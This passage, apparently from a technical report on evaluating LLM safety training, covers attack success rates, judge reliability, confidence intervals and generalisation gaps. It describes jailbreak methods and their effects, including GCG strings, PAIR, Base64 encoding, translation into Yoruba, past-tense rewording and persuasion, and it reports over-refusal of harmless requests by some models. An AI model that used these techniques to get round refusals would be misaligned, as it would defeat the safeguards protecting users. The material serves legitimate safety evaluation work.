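**The loss over time.** The loss shows how close the search came to its objective. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. An average loss of 2 per token gives it a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, while an average of 0.1 gives it e⁻¹, or 37%. The evaluator should plot the loss for each request:

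- If it is still falling at the last step, the search needed more steps.
- If it stays high throughout, the search may be stuck or the code faulty, or the gradients may be a poor guide for this model.
- If it is low but the model still gives no harmful answer, more steps are unlikely to help, and the attack needs a different objective.

**Results against budget.** The evaluator should report the success rate at several budgets, such as 50, 100, 250 and 500 steps. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, more steps would find more failures. A plateau is more reassuring, but it may reflect a limit of the attack. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' study, the success rate of transferred strings levelled off at 15%, which the researchers attribute partly to the strings' quality.

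*AdversariaLLM* recommends testing the current string at every step of the attack and recording the number of queries, the time and the arithmetic operations. It counts the compute used to find a string separately from the compute used to sample answers. A success rate that counts a harmful answer at any step is not comparable with one that counts only answers to the final string.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training through reinforcement learning. They allowed each attack ten steps per HarmBench request. With 128 candidates per step, GCG had 0.5% of its usual budget.

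| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% |

An evaluator who ran only GCG would have concluded that the extra training made the model much less safe. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request, gives the opposite result. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language and so did not prepare the model for GCG's strings. However, results after ten steps don't show how either model would do after 500. The highest attack success rate was 98% for the model without the extra training and 83% for the safety-trained version, which favours the latter.

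A comparison between models is more convincing when different attacks give the same result. Meade and colleagues found that models trained on preferences were extremely hard to break, even with strings optimised directly on them, while models with only supervised fine-tuning were highly vulnerable. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the opposite in Tulu 3. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after supervised fine-tuning and 52% after DPO, and the success rate also rose under PAIR (from 42% to 75%) and JailBroken (from 50% to 67%). The Tulu 3 result is therefore unlikely to be specific to GCG, although it covers only one family of models.

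Kumar and colleagues could have checked their GCG ranking in this way by running one of their re-optimised attacks on all five training methods.

### The dispute over white-box access

Companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, so most attackers can't obtain them. *All you need to break LLMs* therefore favours black-box attacks, which need only the model's answers. It adds that gradient attacks are slow, transfer poorly and optimise for a response that opens by agreeing to the request, whether or not a harmful answer follows. The strings they produce are also unlike anything an ordinary user would write, and some implementations allow token sequences that no user could send.

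When a model's weights are public, however, real attackers have white-box access. They can also edit or retrain the model, as the people who made the abliterated copies in the worked example did. Surviving GCG therefore doesn't show that an open-weight model is safe from everyone who downloads it.

The main argument for white-box testing of a closed model is that it provides a safety margin. A model that withstands an attacker who has its weights should withstand one who doesn't. The test also covers the possibility that the weights leak.

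This argument holds for the strongest possible white-box attack, since someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can, but it fails for a weak one. Against Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests using the weights, while PAIR succeeded on 98% without them. A low GCG rate would therefore not have shown any margin of safety against attackers who lack the weights.

The two sides also disagree about how much the expense of an attack matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the expense, so a defender can succeed by making attacks expensive. Their ten-step GCG runs took 3 to 10 GPU-hours per 200 requests, compared with 0.5 to 1 for the other attacks. GCG's usual budget has 200 times as many candidates and would probably take hundreds of GPU-hours. Nasr and colleagues instead assume an attacker with ample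 compute, because they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

The compute needed to find an attack string is a weak defence if the string works on many requests, because one attacker can run the search and everyone else can use the result. It is a stronger defence if every request needs its own search. Evaluators should therefore check whether the strings work on new requests before they discount a white-box result because of the compute it required.

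For a closed model, the developer should run the best available black-box attack as the main test and add a white-box attack on the same requests. If the white-box attack finds fewer failures than the black-box attack, its result is not evidence about the safety margin, and the developer should report the black-box failure rate.

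## Grading the answers and stating the uncertainty

In all three tests, a judge labels the model's answers harmful or safe. If the judge makes different mistakes on different sets of prompts, the measured rates of harmful answers can disagree even when the model behaves the same way on all three sets. The rates can also differ by chance, because each set has only a few hundred prompts.

### Refusal and harm

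The easiest way to grade is to search each answer for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and count every answer without one as a failure. This measures how often the model doesn't refuse, but an answer that isn't a refusal may still give no harmful help.

Suppose someone asks a model how to break into a neighbour's house and adds an attack string to the request. The model agrees to help, repeats the request, and then produces fragments of code and unrelated words. Phrase matching labels this answer unsafe because it contains no refusal, while a judge that looks for usable instructions labels it safe. Phrase matching can also make the opposite error, counting an answer as a refusal because it opens with an apology, even though it then gives the instructions.

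Attacks garble answers more often than ordinary prompts do, so phrase matching can create a gap between the tests. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 5% of requests with or without an attack. If the attack also garbles 40% of the answers and the rest are plain refusals, phrase matching gives a harmful-answer rate of 5% on the external benchmark and 45% under attack, because it counts the garbled answers as harmful.

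*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) graded the same answers both ways after running GCG against a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DirectHarm4 | 89.9% | 21.2% |
| AdvBench | 33.9% | 35.7% |

The attack worked far better on DirectHarm4 when measured by phrase matching, but better on AdvBench when measured by the judge's labels. The judge's rubric counted even vague signs of willingness to comply, so strict grading can't explain the low figure for DirectHarm4. The researchers point out that models this small sometimes write unrelated or incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor real help. On AdvBench, the harmful rate is higher than the phrase-matching rate, so the judge must have labeled some answers harmful even though they contained a refusal phrase.

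### Models, classifiers and people as judges

To grade harm directly, an evaluator can give a general language model a rubric, use a classifier trained on labelled answers, or have people read the answers. A general model is flexible, but its labels depend on the wording of the rubric. A classifier may be unreliable on answers unlike its training data. Human judgments are the usual reference standard, although people are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree.

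Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a classifier and three general models on 596 answers that three people had already labelled. By majority vote, they had labelled 45% of the answers harmful. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Harmful answers it caught | Its "harmful" labels that were right | Harmful rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
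| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

Changing only the judge could move the reported rate from 3% to 53%. The comparison favours the classifier, because the answers come from a set built to validate it. The general models were also small, and Gao did not tune their rubric. A stronger general model can do much better. In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of answers.

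Judges also err in different directions. GPT-4o-mini mostly missed harmful answers. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe answers and missed only 3 of 186 unsafe ones. So an evaluator can't assume a judge's rates are too high or too low without checking.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) ran seven judges on about 563,000 answers and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.23 overall and 0.10 for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Much of the disagreement was systematic, because some judges check for compliance and others for listed types of harm.

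People find some answers hard to classify too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers and then settled their disagreements, but still classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear answers, and the classifier Llama-Guard matched it on 102. Agreement is probably higher on typical answers, because the sample deliberately included many on which automatic judges disagreed. A rubric should specify how to count partly compliant answers, since a different rule could change the harmful response rate considerably.

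### How the same judge can distort the tests differently

Let θ be the true harmful rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports is then

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

From Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier has an s of 97.4% and an f of about 16%. If those rates held on every prompt set, a true harmful rate of 2% would appear as 17.6%, and a true rate of 90% would appear as 89.3%. But f is probably much lower on an external benchmark, where most safe answers are plain refusals that are easy to recognise.

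False alarms also accumulate when an attack gets several tries at each request and counts as successful if any answer is labeled harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, an attack with 100 tries per request will appear to succeed on about 63% of requests, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. It had the highest success rate of the attacks in one comparison. After they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people considered harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest.

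The same study collected more than 6,000 human labels on answers from four open models and reports that common judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. On unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier graded 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. But people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, and the researchers balanced the sample between harmful and harmless ones. This excludes most plain refusals, so the accuracies don't apply to all answers. They show that judges often fail to tell harmful answers from harmless ones that look suspicious. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong label.

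### An audit for every set

The evaluator should use the same judge, rubric and maximum answer length on all three prompt sets. The judge's error rates can still differ between sets, so people should check a sample of answers from each one.

If s and f are known, solving the equation above for θ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

This correction needs s and f, not just overall accuracy. A judge that labels everything safe is 98% accurate when 2% of answers are harmful, but its s and f are both zero, so the formula cannot be used. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about judges that accept nearly every answer as correct.

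*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test set and the human-audited set. The method works even if harmful answers are more common in one set than the other, but it assumes that s and f are the same in both. That assumption is doubtful when one set contains ordinary answers and the other contains answers to adversarial prompts.

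A simulation by Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, shows how much this can matter. They corrected the success rates of four AI agents using a judge's error rates measured on a different mix of results. The average error in the corrected rates was as high as 24.5 percentage points, and none of the 250 repetitions ranked the four agents correctly. When people instead checked a random sample of each agent's own results, the average error stayed below 0.3 points. The simulation covers task success rather than harm, but the statistical problem is the same.

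A simple audit of this kind might work as follows. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 400 answers under attack. People check all 80 and find that 72 are harmful. They also check a random 100 of the 320 answers that the judge called safe, and find three harmful ones. The estimated harmful rate is

$$\frac{72}{400}+\frac{320}{400}\times\frac{3}{100}=20.4\%$$

Three in 100 is an imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 8.5%. Allowing for that, the harmful rate among these 400 answers is roughly 19% to 25%. When the judge flags few answers, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the answers it labeled safe, so most of the audited answers should come from that group.

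Auditors should not see the judge's label or the model's name. At least two should label each answer independently, because one person can be misled. In two of 80 cases in a separate check by Gao, a human annotator overlooked harmful content because the answer began with a refusal.

### How precise is a rate?

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty about how the model would do on other prompts from the same distribution. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For a share p̂ of n independent prompts, one good choice is the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

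$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 40 requests, the observed rate is 25% and the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 40%. If it gives harmful answers to 100 of 400 requests, the rate is still 25%, but the interval is about 21% to 30%, which is about a third as wide.

A result of zero harmful answers also needs a confidence interval. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to 400 prompts is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, so the result is still compatible with about one harmful answer in 133. When none of the answers to n prompts are harmful, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is close to 3/n.

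The common textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, would run from 0% to 0% here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this method on tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and finds Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones much more reliable.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 100 of 400 prompts and model B to 80. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 5 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 11, so the models might be equally safe.

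But both models answered the same prompts, and some prompts are harder than others. Suppose that both fail on 70 prompts, only A fails on 30, and only B fails on 10. Prompts where both fail or both respond safely contribute nothing to the difference. If the models were equally safe, the other 40 prompts should divide about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The interval for the difference shrinks to about 2 to 8 points.

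Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. With separate samples, an evaluator needs about 1,100 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 25%. With paired prompts, about 300 are enough if the models disagree on 10% of them, as they do here. *evalci* (2026), a software library, can do calculations like these and adjusts the results when an evaluator compares many models at once.

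Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, re-examined a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a published chart. An automated judge rated o1 safe on 87.5% of StrongREJECT prompts and Claude on 78.9%. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would appear only about 0.4% of the time. People who checked the answers found that the judge had underestimated the safety of both models, Claude's by more, and put the rates at 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude. If the models were equally safe, a gap of that size would appear about 38% of the time.

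On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, o1 answered 232 of 250 prompts properly and Claude answered 222. Beyer and colleagues put the chance of such a gap between equally good models at 12%, but they treat the results as separate samples even though both models answered the same prompts. A paired test could give anything from 0.2% to 18%, depending on how many prompts both models failed. Readers can't work out that number from the totals, so evaluators should publish the label for every prompt. Beyer and colleagues accept OpenAI's overall conclusion because larger internal tests supported it.

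### Training seeds and repeated prompts

These intervals describe one trained model. A claim about a training method must also account for differences between training runs. In the worked example, standard DPO on Qwen3-8B had an average attack success rate of 31.6% under GCG, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across three seeds. For a single run on 398 requests, the uncertainty from the choice of requests is about ±4.6 points. The uncertainty in the method's average on the same requests is about ±9.4 points, because three runs are too few to estimate the variation between seeds well. Pooling the three runs into 1,194 answers would wrongly treat the answers as independent and give a much narrower interval.

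Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem. If n prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 400 prompts come in groups of four with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, they are equivalent to about 118 independent prompts. An observed rate of 25% then has an interval of 18% to 34% instead of 21% to 30%. A perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts seems to rule out a true failure rate above 0.6%, but the limit rises to 1.4% if only the 207 prompts that Golchin and Wetter kept count as separate tests.

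Several answers to one prompt, or several rewordings of it, also belong in one group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles rewordings by resampling whole questions. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the rewordings of each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats this many times to see how much the rate varies. The paper also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported for typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

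Ignoring how test items are grouped can make equally good models appear to differ. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 programming tasks from 40 code repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference in 18.8% of simulations. Grouping them by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

### How much the test setup matters

Beyer and colleagues also measured how much routine choices affect an attack's success rate. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests, changing one part of the setup at a time.

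| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, with a system prompt | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template instead | 85% |
| Attack strings may include non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With only 100 requests, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system prompt is too large to be explained that way. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, GCG reached 91% after 250 steps when the code allowed for an invisible whitespace token at the start of the model's answers, and 63% when it didn't.

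An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge. Beyer and colleagues graded 5.3 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks with both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's judge. StrongREJECT's judge gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter criterion, but the gap varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models, even among models derived from the same original. Changing the judge can therefore change which model or attack looks best.

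Many studies generate answers by always taking the model's most probable next token. This makes results easy to reproduce, but can miss harmful answers that users would get with ordinary sampling. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers under realistic settings, though they did not measure the effect.

They also criticize small test sets, since even 150 prompts leave an interval of about 42% to 58% around a rate of 50%. But they acknowledge that strong attacks are expensive and that a few dozen requests can be enough to show a large effect. An evaluator with a limited budget could use a small set to check whether an attack works at all, and a larger one to compare models with similar results.

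### Checking that the model is still useful

If the judge grades harm correctly, a model that refuses everything passes all three safety tests, and so does one that writes only nonsense. Evaluators therefore also need to measure over-refusal and capability.

XSTest is commonly used to measure over-refusal. Its 250 harmless prompts include questions such as how to stab a balloon. The set is small and repetitive, so Beyer and colleagues suggest extending it or using part of CoCoNot, a newer dataset with 1,306 similar prompts. Some larger sets include requests that could have a harmful use, such as help with writing a phishing-like email to learn the warning signs. Refusing such a request may follow the developer's policy, so it should not automatically count as an error.

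The evaluator should grade the answers to harmless prompts for usefulness, not just search them for refusal phrases. A model that writes nonsense never refuses, so phrase matching would give it a perfect score on XSTest's harmless prompts.

A multiple-choice knowledge test isn't a sufficient capability control either. Li, Tang and colleagues compared their baseline model with SafeLM, a model of the same size that other researchers had pretrained on filtered and rewritten text.

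| Control | Baseline | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense, six benchmarks | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| Helpful answers to ordinary requests | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Following exact instructions | 27.4% | 13.1% |

SafeLM did better on the knowledge benchmarks, probably because its pretraining used six times as much text. But it refused harmless requests, such as writing a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style or a nappy advertisement. An evaluator who ran only the knowledge benchmarks would have missed these refusals, so the capability control should include tasks that require the model to write full answers.

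Both controls should use the same system prompt, filters and sampling settings as the safety tests. Otherwise, a developer could run the safety tests with a strict filter and the controls without it, and report a combination of safety and usefulness that no user would get.

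## Why held-out results do not carry over to external benchmarks

A model may do worse on an external benchmark than on held-out prompts because the benchmark covers kinds of harm that were rare in training or uses prompts in an unfamiliar form. The model may also have learned to react to certain wording instead of harmful intent, or it may fail to use knowledge that would let it recognise a harmful request.

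Each of these problems needs a different remedy, but first the evaluator has to know that the model really does worse on the external benchmarks. The worked example couldn't show whether it did, because Kumar and colleagues measured preferences on the held-out pairs and behaviour on the benchmarks.

### How large the drop is

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, tested models on both held-out and external prompts. They trained the models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a smaller version of one of the datasets in the worked example, then tested them on prompts from that dataset and four others. The same two classifiers judged all the answers. The paper reports the results as attack success rates, but they are harmful response rates as this report uses the term, because the prompts were unmodified.

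These are some of the Llama 3 8B results from one of the judges, MD-Judge. IPO and Dr. DPO are variants of DPO meant to cope better with unreliable labels, and ShaPO is the researchers' own method.

| Training | Held-out | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF | SaladBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 54.6% | 87.5% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 26.6% | 14.2% | 41.0% | 23.1% | 31.6% |
| IPO | 26.8% | 14.3% | 33.5% | 21.7% | 30.1% |
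| Dr. DPO | 4.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| ShaPO | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

After standard DPO, the model gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate on held-out prompts (26.6%) and external ones (27.4%, as a simple average). The study's nine versions of the model also ranked in nearly the same order by held-out rate and by average external rate, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was the same for Qwen2.5-7B.

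This supports the suspicion that the tests in the worked example disagreed mainly because one of them measured preferences. It does not prove this, because the two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different models.

However, the average hides large differences between benchmarks. The DPO model did 14 points worse on HarmBench than on held-out prompts, but 12 points better on Do-Not-Answer, so an evaluator who ran only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. Explaining the gap between held-out and external results therefore often requires explaining why one benchmark is harder than another.

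Yang and colleagues propose an explanation of their own, which is that training can leave safe behaviour fragile, so that small changes to the weights undo it. ShaPO looks for the small change to the safety-related weights that raises the loss most, then trains the model to keep the loss low even after that change:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for the change and ρ for its maximum size. The change affects only the 1% of neurons most closely associated with safety.

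When the researchers added this step to standard DPO, the average external rate fell by 2.5 points and the held-out rate rose by about three-quarters of a point. A developer who looked only at the held-out test would have rejected the change. But both effects are small enough to be due to chance, and Dr. DPO had already produced most of the improvement in the table.

### Kinds of harm that are rare in training

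If poor coverage is the cause, the model should fail mainly on kinds of harm that it seldom saw in training. An evaluator can check this by splitting the gap between the two rates into two parts. Let p_c and q_c be the shares of harm type c among the held-out and external prompts, and let r_c and s_c be the model's harmful response rates on that type in each set. Then

$$R_Q-R_P=\sum_c (q_c-p_c)\,r_c+\sum_c q_c\,(s_c-r_c)$$

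The first sum is the effect of the change in the mix of harm types, and the second is the effect of external prompts being harder than held-out prompts of the same type.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of held-out prompts about common kinds of harm and 6% of held-out prompts about rare kinds. On external prompts, the rates are 15% and 30%. In the worked example, rare kinds make up 14% of the training data and 39% of the benchmarks. With those shares, the overall rate rises from 2.6% on held-out prompts to 20.9% on external ones. The larger share of rare kinds accounts for only 1.0 of the 18.3 percentage points.

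In this invented case, the model handles rare kinds of harm fairly well when the prompts come from the training source, so a lack of examples can't be the main problem. Kumar and colleagues could not split the gap this way because they reweighted using only external rates.

A broad category such as fraud may include schemes that never appear in the training data, so it can hide gaps in coverage. A more direct test is to add training prompts about the rare kinds of harm, written in the same style as the existing ones. If coverage is the problem, the external rate should fall for those kinds and change little for the others.

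Safety training with few examples can carry over to new plain requests. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 base models to refuse requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on 200 plain requests from two external benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench.

With 800 harmful training requests, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the test requests and the 70-billion-parameter model to 11.0%. With 5,000, the rates fell to 3.5% and 1.5%. The larger training set also had 12 times as many ordinary requests, so the extra harmful requests may not account for all of the improvement.

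The larger training set did not reliably help with disguised requests. When the researchers put the test requests into popular jailbreak templates, the smaller model's rate rose from 31.5% with the small training set to 45.5% with the large one. Training on more plain requests evidently doesn't teach a model to recognise every disguise.

### Forms of input that safety training did not reach

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalisation" for a gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. Pretraining uses a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may learn to follow requests in forms where it never learned to refuse them.

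The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of 32 harmful prompts in plain English. When the prompts were encoded in Base64 and asked for Base64 answers, the rate was 34%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded prompts, but 91% of its results were unclear, largely because it could not read the encoding.

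Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't solve the problem by itself, because each new ability creates another form of input for safety training to cover.

But the unfamiliar input explains only part of the Base64 result. When just the prompt was in Base64, GPT-4's rate was 9%, or three prompts instead of one. Most of the increase appeared only when the answer was also in Base64.

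The language of a prompt can affect whether a model refuses it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a test of three chat models on 572 harmful prompts translated into each of 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the prompts and Qwen2.5-7B with 74.9%. Format can matter too. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports safety failures when harmful requests are written as multiple-choice questions, with large differences between models.

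An evaluator can test for mismatched generalisation by sending the same harmful requests in a familiar and an unfamiliar form, along with harmless requests in the unfamiliar form. If the model answers the harmless requests well and refuses the harmful ones only in the familiar form, its abilities extend further than its safety training. If it can't answer the harmless requests, a low rate of harmful responses in the unfamiliar form may only mean that it didn't understand the requests.

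Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, suggest making such differences between equivalent inputs a main target of safety research.

Mismatched generalisation probably explains less of the gap on ordinary benchmarks, which mostly use plain English prompts. When Xie and colleagues rewrote SORRY-Bench's commands as questions, compliance changed by at most 13 points. The effect should be larger when a benchmark uses translations or unusual formats.

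### Wording in place of intent

A model can also fail on plain English if it has learned a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a feature that accompanies harm in the training data but not always elsewhere. If most harmful training prompts contain words such as "steal" or "illegally", a model can do well on held-out prompts by refusing any prompt that contains those words. It will then answer harmful requests that don't contain them.

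In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, so a request for instructions became a question about how people used to do the same thing. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a harmful answer. They repeated the experiment with the future tense for comparison.

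| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

The 20 tries explain only part of the increase for the reworded requests, since GPT-4o's rate was already 57% after one past-tense rewording. The rates also depend on which model judges the responses. GPT-4o's past-tense rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, as in the table, but 65% with Llama 3 70B.

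The future-tense results suggest that the past tense is only part of the cause. Both versions turn a blunt command into a milder question, and for GPT-4o this change was enough to raise the rate to 61% even in the future tense. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense seems to have mattered much more. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which tests image generators, also reports that changing the verbs by a fixed rule works much less well than having a language model reword the request.

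The results by harm type are consistent with models relying on a shortcut. For most models, past-tense requests about hacking and fraud nearly always succeeded, while those about harassment and sexual content succeeded less often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment and sexual content still contain words that signal harm after the rewording.

A question in the past tense may be a different request from the same question in the present tense. Someone who asks how people once made a weapon could be interested in history, and a general answer might be appropriate. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it answers, had a past-tense attack success rate of 78%, but its answers tended to be less specific, and some would have been little use to an attacker.

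Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When the refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to 24%. At 5% it fell to zero, but the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%.

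The model could therefore apply its safety training to new past-tense requests once it had seen examples of that form. But this doesn't show that it had learned to recognise intent, because it might only have learned another shortcut. The results are also from 2024 models, and later ones may have been trained on past-tense requests. Models have remained vulnerable to rewording more generally, since Golchin and Wetter got harmful answers from models released as late as 2026 by removing alarming phrases.

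An evaluator can separate wording from intent by writing four versions of each prompt. The table below gives the refusal rates to expect.

| Request | Model follows intent | Model follows wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | High | High |
| Harmful, neutral words | High | Low |
| Harmless, alarming words | Low | High |
| Harmless, neutral words | Low | Low |

An ordinary benchmark covers only the top row, where the two kinds of model look the same. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a test that covers more of the table by using held-out pairs of harmful and harmless prompts close to the boundary of what the model should refuse.

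The harmless versions matter because a model can learn to refuse a prompt's format rather than its harmful content. In a study by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 resisted all of the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, so it may have learned to refuse role play in general.

Comparing results on separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts is less informative. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) uses newly generated prompts of both kinds. Gemini 3 answered all the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful ones. Claude 3.5 answered 67.8% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful ones. Across the 14 models in the main results, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.78.

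Deniz and colleagues attribute this pattern to surface features that the harmful and harmless prompts share. But models that detect intent equally well could also produce it if some are more cautious than others. The four versions would help distinguish these explanations, because a cautious model that responds to intent should not become less cautious when only the wording changes.

### Knowledge that the model does not use

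A model that has learned a shortcut may still have the knowledge to recognise a disguised request as harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this by sampling many answers to each request and counting the request as a failure only if none of the answers was safe. Usually, one harmful answer is enough to count an attack as successful.

The table gives failure rates for the smaller model, trained on 5,000 harmful requests. "One answer" means the model always output its most probable next token. The last column is for a version that Wang and colleagues trained to reason before answering.

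| Requests | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | One answer, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the falling rates that the model has enough knowledge to handle these requests but doesn't use it consistently. The sampling test alone is weak evidence for this. A model that refuses at random 5% of the time would refuse 96% of requests at least once in 64 tries, even if it recognised none of them as harmful. Sampling can also produce nonsense, which a judge may label safe. Running the same test on harmless requests in the same disguises would show how often the model refuses without good reason.

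The reasoning results are stronger evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o write step-by-step reasoning about each training request, kept the examples that ended in a refusal, and trained the model on them. The reasoning may have taught the model new facts about harm as well as how to use what it already knew, so we can't fully separate these two effects using the lower rates.

A follow-up test avoids most of this problem. The researchers attacked the 70-billion-parameter models with PAIR and then added a short reminder to consider safety even in fictional situations. The reminder cut the attack's success rate from 58% to 4% for the model with reasoning training, but only from 94% to 84% for the model trained on plain refusals. Since the reminder contained no information about the individual requests, the reasoning model must already have been able to recognise most of them as harmful.

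A model can recognise that a response is harmful and still give it. An intermediate version of the smaller model gave its own reasoning a safety score of zero, then wrote the harmful answer. With a small training set, training on reasoning alone left the failure rate on jailbreak templates at 30.0%, about the same as training on plain refusals. Adding self-assessment lowered the rate to 11.0%, and requiring the final answer to take account of the safety score lowered it to 4.5%.

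Methods other than written reasoning can also improve results on disguised requests. Circuit Breakers, which changes the model's internal representations, had a rate of 2% on past-tense requests, compared with 6% for reasoning training on the same starting model. Nasr and colleagues later broke it with an adaptive attack, so the low rate does not mean it is secure.

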